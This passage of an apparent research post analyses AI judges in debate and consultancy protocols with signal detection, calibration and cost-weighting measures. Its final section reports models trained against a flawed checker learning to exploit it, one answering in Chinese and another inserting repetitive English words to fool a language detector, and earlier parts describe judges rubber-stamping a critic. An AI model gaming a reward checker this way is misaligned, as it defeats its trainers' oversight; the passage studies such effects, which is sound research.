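| Macro-F1 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.741 |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.4% | 62.8% | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| d′ | 0.64 | 1.20 | 2.28 | 1.89 |
| c | −0.08 | −1.13 | −1.06 | −0.97 |

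Consultancy clearly made the judge more willing to agree, since c dropped by more than a full standard deviation. It is less clear whether the judge also became more discerning, because balanced accuracy barely changed while d′ almost doubled. If d′ had stayed at 0.64, a judge lenient enough to endorse 33 of the incorrect answers would have endorsed about 63 of the correct ones, and its balanced accuracy would have fallen to about 59%. Opus 4.5 endorsed 69 correct answers, so the only evidence for better discrimination is about six additional correct answers endorsed.

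That is a weak basis because the consultancy judge rejected only three correct answers, and z changes very quickly when a rate is close to 0 or 1. The judge's d′ would have been 0.85 if it had rejected six, 1.67 if it had rejected one, and infinite if it had rejected none.

Without the assumption of equal spread, a change of criterion alone could explain both sets of verdicts, if the evidence varied about 1.7 times as much among incorrect answers as among correct ones. Cacioli found the opposite pattern, which counts against this explanation. But nobody has measured the spreads for Opus 4.5 in this task, and we can't tell from the yes/no verdicts whether the explanation is right.

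The comparison of consultancy with debate is clearer. In debate, the judge endorsed two more correct answers and 11 fewer incorrect ones than in consultancy. A change of criterion alone can't produce this result, whatever the shape of the evidence curves, because it moves TPR and FPR in the same direction. The judge therefore discriminated better in debate, although the exact d′ of 2.28 is unreliable because it depends on a single rejected correct answer.

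However, d′ describes the verdicts, not where the judge got its information. The debate judge's error rates are close to the critic's, so it may have become "more discerning" mostly by copying a better classifier. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judges' behavior is rubber-stamping. In their largest Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop may occur because the critic makes its mistakes on harder problems.

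### Wrong endorsements as a share of wrong answers

Calculating d′ from published results requires checking the denominator of each error rate. Elasky and colleagues report that the false positive rate falls by 7.3 to 10.0 points between consultancy and debate, measured as a share of all answers. The falls are much larger when measured as a share of incorrect answers alone.

| Judge | Wrong endorsements, share of all answers | Wrong endorsements, share of incorrect answers | Fall in true FPR |
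|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 16.0% → 8.7% | 61% → 33% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 18.3% → 8.3% | 49% → 22% | 27 points |
| Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 27.7% → 18.5% | 70% → 47% | 23 points |

The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that debate mainly helps judges reject wrong answers. But using the published shares as rates would badly distort a signal detection analysis. For Opus 4.5 in consultancy, treating 27.7% as the FPR and the 2.5% share of wrongly rejected answers as one minus the TPR gives a d′ of 2.55 instead of 1.20.

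Elasky and colleagues also published macro-F1 scores for the same runs, which can be used to check the error shares. Macro-F1 computed from the shares is within 0.01 of the published score for 19 of the 20 combinations of judge and format in code and puzzles. The exception is Gemini 3 Flash in openings-only consultancy, where the published score is 0.719 and the shares give 0.739, assuming 62.5% of the answers were correct, as in the other formats.

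A different set of answers would explain the mismatch. If 81 of the 120 answers in that run were correct instead of 75, the score would be exactly 0.719, and the published counts of changed verdicts would also fit. The judge would then have endorsed 70% of answers in openings-only consultancy and 80% in consultancy, each five points higher than the changed verdicts imply if 62.5% of answers were correct. Part of the difference between these two Gemini runs would also have come from the answers rather than the proposer's speeches.

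### Two judges on code

Each code experiment had almost a thousand problems, so a few verdicts make less difference to d′. Calculating d′ and c from the published error shares distinguishes a judge that became more discerning from one that only became more willing to agree.

| Judge | What it saw | TPR | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Answer only | 0.94 | 0.65 | 1.15 | −0.95 |
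| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.39 | −0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 0.95 | 0.33 | 2.12 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer and critic's opening | 0.83 | 0.32 | 1.41 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | Full debate | 0.88 | 0.43 | 1.38 | −0.51 |

Qwen3.5-35B was already lenient when given only the answer, and the proposer's speeches did not change its criterion. The small rise in d′ could be due to chance. Debate made this judge more discerning and somewhat stricter.

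The comparison of protocols left open whether the consultancy judge did worse only because it was too lenient. From these figures, the equal-spread model predicts that if both judges had used a neutral criterion, balanced accuracy would have been about 76% in consultancy and 86% in debate, shrinking the gap from 14 points to about 10. On this estimate, leniency explains less than a third of debate's advantage, although only graded scores could confirm it.

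Qwen3-4B endorsed more readily after the later speeches, and this was almost entirely a change of criterion. Its c fell by 0.28, while its d′ stayed almost the same. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points and balanced accuracy fell by about 2.5, so someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the extra speeches had no effect.

### Can the criterion move by itself?

In principle, a researcher can change a judge's criterion without affecting its discrimination. Several 2026 experiments tested how well this holds for language models.

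In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six small open-weight models, each before and after post-training, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. To shift the models' criterion, Laubrock told them in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, without changing the texts. Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUC of the models' graded preferences between the two answers, so it did not depend on a model's threshold.

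In many of the 72 comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer, which left little room for its criterion to move. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while d′ shifted reliably in only three and changed by an average of 0.10 across the 14. Still, across all 72 comparisons, d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of them. Even swapping the order of the two answer options moved the criterion by an average of 0.78. Laubrock concludes that a criterion belongs to a model together with its prompt, so a judge measured as lenient in one experiment may be strict in another.

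*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* found a similar result in a task much closer to judging debates. Three models checked 465 correct and 929 incorrect step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In some checks, the context already contained a finished exchange in which the model had audited a different solution and then been asked to repair it. The control was an unrelated exchange of the same length.

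In the earlier audit, wrong rejections of correct solutions fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings of the instructions. The criterion, c, moved towards leniency in all 15, and the shift remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′, which measures discrimination, remained significant after correction. Discrimination may still have changed, because the experiment measured d′ only half as precisely as c, which is half the sum of two terms while d′ is their full difference.

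Leniency may have been an improvement here. The researchers read 50 of the wrong rejections and found that 82% of the models' objections were mistaken. One of the three models, Ministral-3-14B, rejected 69% of correct solutions without any earlier exchange, so more leniency was warranted. Surprisingly, it became even more lenient when the earlier audit had found a real error, though one might expect such an example to make it stricter.

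#### When longer explanations make judges stricter

A proposer's defense made Opus 4.5 more lenient, but explanations can also make a judge stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements. Each of the 19 tasks had one correct recommendation and one that broke exactly one requirement. The judge always had a customer review that revealed the broken requirement.

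The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the "procedural trace", an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. The trace was either absent, a four-step summary or a longer walkthrough of every requirement. In the most elaborate version, the assistant also claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the flawed recommendation broke.

The table gives combined results for all five judges in the condition where the reviews did not name the restaurant. Chen and colleagues count a rejection as positive, so the sign of c is reversed here so that a positive value means a strict judge.

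| Trace | Correct recommendations rejected | Flawed recommendations rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 80% | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Summary | 50% | 99% | 75% | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 60% | 100% | 70% | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| Walkthrough and false check | 60% | 100% | 70% | 2.68 | +1.58 |

Longer traces made the judges reject more correct work, and accuracy fell by ten points. Most of the change came from the three open-weight models, while two Claude Opus models changed much less. About 60% of the stated reasons for wrong rejections were that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurant eliminated this complaint and greatly reduced wrong rejections, but the three open-weight models still wrongly rejected more work as traces got longer.

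Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces changed the judges' criterion but not their discrimination. The evidence is good for a stricter criterion but weak for constant discrimination. With the two longest traces, the judges rejected every flawed recommendation, which would make d′ infinite. The researchers applied a standard correction that replaces a rate of 100% with one slightly below it, and the resulting d′ depends heavily on that correction.

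Wrong rejections by qwen3-next-80b, the most affected judge, rose from 58% to 96%. The published criterion values imply that its d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7, although according to the paper d′ did not collapse. Neither d′ value reliably measures discrimination, because the judge caught essentially every flawed recommendation in both conditions. Showing whether the traces affected the judges' ability as well as their strictness would require errors hard enough that the judges sometimes miss them.

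A trace and a proposer's defense may have opposite effects because they were tested on different tasks. Chen and colleagues' judges were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should check its claims against the reviews, so every extra claim gave them something else to confirm. An explanation of a puzzle can instead give the judge a rule it had failed to find. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of text on the same task.

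#### Changing the criterion on purpose

Dong and colleagues moved the criterion directly. They made a model more willing to act by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, then trained the model to imitate its own altered behavior. In four models from three developers, this training shifted the criterion without a significant change in discrimination. Accuracy rose in models that had been too cautious and fell in those that had been too willing to act, as signal detection theory predicts.

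The results were less clear when the researchers altered the activations without training. On the tool-use benchmark, gemma-2-9b had a very strict criterion of +0.78, and relaxing it to +0.59 raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Mistral-24B moved from +0.39 to −0.13, much closer to neutral, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. This benchmark offers four possible replies, so a model can correctly decide against using a tool and still choose the wrong alternative. Training on correct answers, by contrast, both raised discrimination and moved the criterion.

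## What do a judge's stated probabilities add?

A yes/no verdict doesn't show how sure the judge was. A stated probability that the answer is correct does, but the ROC curve uses only the order of these probabilities. A judge that gives every correct answer 0.98 and every incorrect one 0.97 has a perfect AUC, though its probabilities are useless at face value. Calibration depends on their actual values. A judge is calibrated if 80% of the answers to which it gives 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other probability it states.

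The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of answers that are correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a judge reads 100 answers, 80 of them correct. It gives a probability of 0.95 to 60 answers, of which 54 are correct, and 0.8 to the other 40, of which 26 are correct. The judge is overconfident by 0.05 in the first bin and 0.15 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

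### A calibrated judge that knows nothing

A judge that gives every answer in this batch 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but its probabilities don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, call this the climatological forecast, after a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning. They also note that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, a score that a judge can optimize only by reporting its actual probability estimates. The overconfident judge could reduce its ECE to zero by giving every answer 0.8, but it would then discard all its information about which answers are more likely to be correct.

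Two common scores are proper. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to what turned out to be true). Lower is better for both. If an answer's true chance of being correct is *t* and the judge states *s*, the expected Brier score is:

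*t*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *t*)*s*² = *t*(1 − *t*) + (*s* − *t*)²

The judge can only affect the last term, which is smallest when *s* = *t*. Log loss is also smallest on average when *s* = *t*, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Giving an incorrect answer a 0.99 probability of being correct results in a log loss of 4.6, and giving it 0.9999 results in 9.2, while the Brier score for a single answer never exceeds 1.

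The overconfident judge has a Brier score of 0.156, barely better than the 0.160 of the judge that always states 0.8. If it had stated 0.90 and 0.65, the true shares in its two bins, it would have scored 0.145. Overconfidence therefore removes most of the advantage it could have had over the judge that always states 0.8.

The Brier score also moves with prevalence. A judge that always states the prevalence *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half the answers are correct and 0.16 when 80% are. Its log loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50. A team that switched from assigned to open consultancy could therefore report a much better Brier score for a judge that ignores every argument. The Brier skill score takes this baseline out:

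skill = 1 − Brier score / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Skill is 0 for a judge that always states the prevalence, negative for one that does worse than that, and 1 for a perfect judge. The overconfident judge has a skill of 0.03 and would have a skill of 0.09 if it were calibrated.

Subtracting the baseline removes the improvement that requires no skill, but the score still depends on prevalence. Suppose the hypothetical judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5 states, with each verdict, the share of answers receiving that verdict that are correct. When 80% of all answers are correct, it states 0.88 for those it endorses and 0.44 for those it rejects.

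| Correct answers | Brier score, always states the prevalence | Brier score, hypothetical judge | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.202 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.132 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.12 |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row. For a calibrated judge that states only two different probabilities, skill equals the square of the Matthews coefficient, so, like the coefficient, it can differ between protocols just because their prevalence differs.

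### Correcting a probability for a new prevalence

A judge that is calibrated on one batch will usually be miscalibrated on a batch with a different prevalence. The correction is easiest in odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being incorrect. By Bayes' rule:

odds that the answer is correct = prevalence odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how much more often such evidence turns up with correct answers than with incorrect ones. If that ratio stays the same, only the prevalence odds need replacing:

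new odds = stated odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose a judge learned to state probabilities on data where half the answers were correct, and it now states 0.8. The stated odds are 4 and the old prevalence odds are 1. In a batch where 90% of answers are correct, the prevalence odds are 9, so the new odds are 4 × 9 = 36 and the probability is 36/37, or about 0.97. In a batch where 20% are correct, the prevalence odds are 0.25, so the new odds are 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the probability is 0.5.

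Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, already called this formula well known. They tested it on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 90% of the test cases, the correction raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.0%. When the test cases were evenly split, the correction changed nothing, as it should.

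Their own contribution was a method for when the new prevalence is unknown. It starts from the old prevalence, corrects every probability, uses the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate of prevalence, and repeats. Suppose the hypothetical judge learned its two statements at 50% prevalence and then reads a large batch in which 80% of answers are correct. The first three estimates are 56%, 61% and 64%, and the estimates eventually settle at 80%. On the artificial data, the estimates averaged 85.6% when the true prevalence was 90%, but correcting with them gave an accuracy of 91.6%, almost as good as correcting with the true prevalence.

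This method is sure to find the true prevalence only if the classifier is calibrated for every class, and most modern classifiers are overconfident (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*).

Both versions of the correction also assume label shift, which means the proportion of correct answers can change in the new batch, but the correct and incorrect answers must be of the same kinds as before. A stronger proposer may break this assumption by making subtler mistakes. Changing the protocol can break it too, because a judge that has read a defense or a critique is working from different evidence. The correction can remove the effect of different prevalences when comparing consultancy and debate, but each protocol needs its own calibration data.

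Multiplying every probability's odds by the same number never changes the order of the answers, so the AUC stays the same, but the cutoff changes. At 90% prevalence, a corrected probability of 0.5 corresponds to a stated probability of only 0.1, so the correction is a principled way to set the judge's cutoff.

### Do language models use a stated base rate?

Telling the judge the prevalence and letting it make the adjustment might be simpler. Laubrock told six small models that either 20% or 80% of a set of German texts were AI-written, and also measured how far their probabilities moved. The odds for an 80% share are 16 times those for a 20% share, so an ideal observer's log-odds would rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text.

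Before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the models moved by 0.18 to 1.40, at most about half the ideal shift. After it, five of the six moved by 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, moved by 1.21.

For a text with no evidence either way, an ideal observer would say 20% under one prompt and 80% under the other. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B had a shift of 10.65, which would mean answers of about 0.5% and 99.5% if it were split evenly around one half. But the same model's shift fell to 5.61 when the prompt gave identical information with the share of human texts named first.

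Part of the overreaction comes from a general tendency to extremes, since the post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds to individual texts. Their shift also varied a lot from text to text, whereas Bayes' rule requires the same shift for every text. These models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Until someone shows that they do, it is safer to leave the prevalence out of the prompt and correct the probabilities afterwards.

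### Scoring a judge over a range of prevalences

Correctable probabilities allow a different kind of evaluation. Flores and colleagues, writing about medical prediction, object that accuracy tests a model at one threshold and one prevalence, although hospitals differ in how common a disease is and how serious each kind of error is. AUC covers many thresholds but ignores calibration. They also show that, for a calibrated model, AUC amounts to accuracy averaged over a range of prevalences. That range depends on the model's own scores, so two models' accuracy may be averaged over different ranges.

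They propose that the evaluator choose the range:

1. Fix the relative cost of the two kinds of error, which determines the threshold.
2. Set a lower and an upper bound on the prevalence the model is likely to meet.
3. At each prevalence in between, correct the probabilities, apply the threshold and score the resulting decisions.
4. Average the scores, spacing the prevalences evenly in log-odds.

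With that spacing, a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 has about half its weight below one in 1,000 and half above. The average is a simple log score that ignores differences between probabilities too high or too low to affect any decision in the range. Ordinary log loss averages over every possible prevalence, including many that will never occur.

Their proposal can change which AI judge scores higher. In the invented example below, the lenient judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5, and the strict judge has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1. Both kinds of error count equally, so the score is accuracy. The "As given" scores come from following the judge's verdicts. The "Corrected" scores come from turning each verdict into a probability, adjusting it for the prevalence and accepting the answer if the result is above 0.5.

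| Correct answers | Lenient, as given | Lenient, corrected | Strict, as given | Strict, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 82% | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| 90% | 86% | 90% | 72% | 90% |
| Average from 50% to 90% | 79.3% | 79.9% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

When verdicts are taken at face value, the lenient judge is four points better on average. After correction, the strict judge is slightly ahead, because its rejections at high prevalence are no longer a reason to discard the answer. At 90% prevalence, neither judge's verdict is strong enough to change the decision, so the best policy with either judge is to accept every answer.

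Flores and colleagues illustrate the method with predictions of death in hospital. The model had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but it was badly miscalibrated for them. When the two groups were compared at equal death rates, the model was less accurate for African American patients throughout the range. They warn that the public dataset includes too few African American patients to support a general conclusion.

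The main difficulty with using this method for AI judges is that step 3 assumes users know the prevalence when they make decisions, and often they don't. The method also assumes label shift, and a judge can have a good average score and still fail at one end of the range.

### How well calibrated are AI judges?

Studies of AI judges mostly find overconfidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found it in tests of 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of difficult judging tasks, using ECE, two variants of ECE, the Brier score and log loss.

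How researchers obtain a judge's probabilities affects how closely they match observed frequencies. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two methods on 490 pairs of answers. One asked the judge for the probability that answer A was better. The other read the probability that the model assigned to the word "A" when it gave its verdict. The average gap between probability and observed frequency was 0.12 for the first method and 0.27 for the second. Most of the second method's probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. According to the paper, this method measures the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer format.

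Even the better method put two groups in the middle of the scale in the wrong order. Answer A won 46% of the time when the judge stated about 0.69, but 53% of the time when it stated about 0.43. Rescaling can't fix this without merging the two groups. The averages weight every bin equally, however few pairs it contains, so they are not directly comparable with an ECE.

Simple overconfidence is easier to fix. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a small classifier to grade answers against a reference. Its probabilities were already reasonable, and temperature scaling made them almost perfectly calibrated. This method divides the log-odds by a constant, here 1.75, which turns a stated 0.95 into 0.84. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead trains a linear model on the judge's internal activations to minimize the Brier score. Both approaches need labelled examples, and a correction fitted on one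 kind of task may fail on another, a risk that *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines.

#### Consultancy against debate

The clearest comparison of the two protocols comes from human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false, with GPT-4o as consultant or as both debaters. Half the participants held mainstream views and half were skeptical. Over 448 sessions of each protocol, the Brier score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Judges were overconfident under both, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

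A judge who answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, so the consultancy judges' confidence ratings were worse than no information. Some of the difference between protocols reflects accuracy, which was 70% in debate and 60% in consultancy. Judges who always stated their group's accuracy as their confidence would have scored 0.21 in debate and 0.24 in consultancy, so accuracy accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap. The rest comes from how judges distributed their confidence. For example, among mainstream participants who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancy and 10 in debate.

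The scale may have inflated both scores. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and a person with no idea which of two answers is right might reasonably choose 0. Reading that 0 as a probability treats the person as certain that their answer is wrong.

The evidence for AI judges is older. Khan and colleagues (2024) read GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities for the two answers on the same transcripts their human judges saw. The model was overconfident under every protocol and most of all in consultancy. It sometimes reversed its choice when the two answers swapped places and was more than 98% confident both times. The human judges were underconfident in debate and had lower Brier scores there than in consultancy.

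A judge's confidence can be useful even when it is badly calibrated, as long as more confident verdicts are right more often. When Khan and colleagues discarded human debate verdicts below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. GPT-4-Turbo was also more accurate in debate than in consultancy, whatever share of the questions was kept. Carro and colleagues report a weaker effect for people judging debates about unfamiliar technologies. Accuracy was 61% over all verdicts and 75% for those with at least 85% confidence, but only 28% of verdicts reached that level.

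### When the judge only says yes or no

Elasky and colleagues collected only binary verdicts, so nobody can compute a Brier score for their judges' confidence. But a verdict can still be turned into a probability. Researchers need a set of answers with true labels, like the one Lee and colleagues use to estimate a judge's TPR and TNR. The share of endorsed answers that are correct becomes the probability for a "yes", and the share of rejected answers that are correct becomes the probability for a "no". Here is the calculation for Opus 4.5's verdicts on 119 puzzle answers, 72 of them correct:

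| What the judge saw | Correct after a "yes" | Correct after a "no" | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71% (47 of 66) | 47% (25 of 53) | 0.06 |
| Consultancy | 68% (69 of 102) | 18% (3 of 17) | 0.13 |
| Debate | 76% (71 of 93) | 4% (1 of 26) | 0.38 |

The proposer's defense made a "yes" slightly less informative and a "no" much more informative. An answer that this judge rejects even after hearing the case for it is probably wrong. After a debate, a "no" is nearly decisive, but an answer that gets a "yes" still has about a one-in-four chance of being wrong. The skill figures are somewhat optimistic because the probabilities were tested on the same verdicts used to estimate them. The figures for "no" are also based on very few answers.

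The odds formula adjusts these probabilities for a new prevalence, under the same label-shift assumption. It also shows when a yes/no judge is worth consulting. For the hypothetical judge, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a "no" multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If both errors are equally bad, the judge's verdict changes the decision only when between 36% and 83% of answers are correct. Below 36%, even an endorsed answer is probably wrong, and above 83%, even a rejected answer is probably right. Evaluators can also use the same error rates to correct the total number of endorsements.

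Two probabilities per protocol don't distinguish a confident "yes" from a hesitant one. Running the judge several times and counting the endorsements gives a finer scale, but the repeated verdicts share the judge's biases. When Khan and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated judgments by GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy rose by four points in debate and fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Where possible, asking for a probability alongside the verdict takes little extra work, and the stated probabilities can be checked against the same labels.

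## How should wrong approvals and wrong rejections be weighed?

A probability of 0.7 that an answer is correct doesn't tell a developer whether to accept it. That also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A wrong approval endorses an incorrect answer, and a wrong rejection turns down a correct one. If right verdicts cost nothing, then:

expected cost per answer = prevalence × FNR × cost of a wrong rejection + (1 − prevalence) × FPR × cost of a wrong approval

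The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, or 1 − TPR. Only the ratio of the weights given to the two errors affects which judge has the lower weighted total, so we can give a wrong rejection a weight of 1 and a wrong approval a weight of *r*. The hypothetical judge that makes 8 wrong rejections and 10 wrong approvals in 100 answers has a weighted total of 18 if *r* is 1 and 48 if *r* is 4.

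The same costs determine how sure a judge should be before it endorses an answer. If the answer has a probability *s* of being correct, endorsing it has an expected cost of (1 − *s*) × *r*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *s*. Endorsing is cheaper when:

*s* > *r* / (1 + *r*)

The standard reference for this rule is Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The approval threshold is 0.5 when both errors are equally bad, 0.8 when a wrong approval is four times as bad, and 0.2 when a wrong rejection is four times as bad. Prevalence doesn't appear in the rule because a calibrated probability already reflects it.

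### The costs inside familiar metrics

Reporting accuracy means choosing a value for *r*, because one minus accuracy is the expected cost when both errors cost 1. One minus balanced accuracy is the average of FNR and FPR, which the cost formula reproduces if a wrong approval costs prevalence / (1 − prevalence) times as much as a wrong rejection. The best threshold for balanced accuracy is therefore the prevalence.

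The F1 scores have no fixed ratio for weighting wrong approvals against wrong rejections, but we can calculate how much one more error of either kind would lower the scores. The table gives the results for the hypothetical judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5.

| Metric | Implied *r*, 50% correct | 80% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 4 | 9 |
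| Macro-F1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| F1 for "correct" only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence, but the relative weight it gives to wrong approvals and wrong rejections does. On the puzzles that Opus 4.5 judged, where 60.5% of answers were correct, a wrong approval counts 1.5 times as much as a wrong rejection. On the larger Qwen pairing's programs, 73.7% of which were correct, it counts 2.8 times as much. Few people would argue that a higher share of correct programs makes approving a bad program worse than approving a bad puzzle solution.

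Macro-F1 can weigh wrong approvals and wrong rejections differently for two protocols tested on the same answers, because the weighting also depends on the judge's verdicts. For Opus 4.5, the ratio between the two weights is about 1.3 when the judge sees only the answer and 2.1 in consultancy.

### A break-even for Opus 4.5

The proposer's defense made Opus 4.5 much more lenient, and the metrics disagreed about whether this was an improvement. The error shares from Elasky and colleagues show what the disagreement is about. Per 100 answers, the judge made 16.0 wrong approvals and 21.0 wrong rejections in openings-only consultancy, and 27.7 and 2.5 in full consultancy. The defense therefore prevented 18.5 wrong rejections and added 11.7 wrong approvals. Full consultancy is cheaper only if:

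*r* < 18.5 / 11.7 ≈ 1.58

The whole-number counts give a break-even ratio of 22/14, or 1.57. Accuracy uses a ratio of 1, so it clearly favors full consultancy. Balanced accuracy shows almost no difference because its ratio, 1.53, is just below the break-even.

The figure is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 0.8 to 3, because it comes from a net change of only 36 verdicts. It also applies only to a batch in which 60.5% of answers are correct. If the judge kept the same error rates, the break-even would be about 1.0 with 50% of answers correct and 9.2 with 90% correct.

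Debate produced 18.5 wrong approvals and 0.8 wrong rejections, fewer of both than full consultancy, so it is better however the two errors are weighted. The same is true of the other two pairings in which debate clearly helped, although in the larger Qwen pairing the wrong rejections were almost equal. The weights affect the ranking only when one protocol makes more errors of one kind and fewer of the other. In the smaller Qwen pairing, for example, the later debate speeches removed 3.9 wrong rejections per 100 answers but added 3.8 wrong approvals, so they were worth including only if a wrong approval is no worse than a wrong rejection.

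A comparison should also include the option of ignoring the judge. Only 71 of the debate judge's 93 endorsements were right, so once *r* exceeds 3.2, rejecting every answer gives a lower weighted error than following that judge. Openings-only consultancy has a lower weighted error than debate when *r* exceeds about 8, but at that point rejecting every answer is better than using either.

### Rewards for training

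Elasky and colleagues argue that wrong approvals matter more than wrong rejections when verdicts are used as training rewards. In their view, a wrong approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. They did not train any models to test this.

The second half of the argument understates the harm of wrong rejections. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to each problem. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. So when the judge rejects a correct answer and approves others in the group, the correct answer becomes less likely relative to the approved ones.

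#### Random errors

If a judge errs at random among correct answers and among incorrect ones, a correct answer earns a reward equal to the TPR on average, and an incorrect one earns the FPR. The difference, TPR − FPR, is Youden's J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of GRPO in which the AI being trained improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative.

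They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping unit test results. Each row below averages five runs, scored on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
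| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The two rows with a J of 0.3 compare the two kinds of error directly. Wrong approvals did more damage, but the gap of 1.4 points is only about eight problems. This result is the opposite of what Rad and colleagues' formula for late-stage learning predicts, although they say it supports the formula. Under the formula, mistakes disappear faster when there are no wrong rejections.

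Their main equation offers a better explanation. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so the same J produces faster learning when rewards vary less. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the judge that makes only wrong rejections endorses about 4% of the answers, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The judge that makes only wrong approvals endorses 74%, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Learning should therefore be about 2.3 times as fast with the first judge. This advantage disappears when half the answers are correct, and above that, learning should be faster with the judge that makes only wrong approvals. So even when errors are random, which kind is worse depends on the base rate.

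J doesn't fully predict the effect of random errors either. Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of rewards in two ways, both giving a J of 0.8. When they flipped the rewards of a whole group together, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.891, close to the 0.900 it reached without noise. When they flipped the rewards of individual answers, it reached 0.864, though that figure is based on only two runs. *Checking the Checkers* also cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong, even though J was still 0.4.

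#### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Real judges make systematic errors, and a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise accurate checker. They trained two small models on decimal arithmetic problems, which the models initially solved about 20% of the time.

In the most extreme test of wrong rejections, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. It rejected almost everything at first, so J started near zero. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

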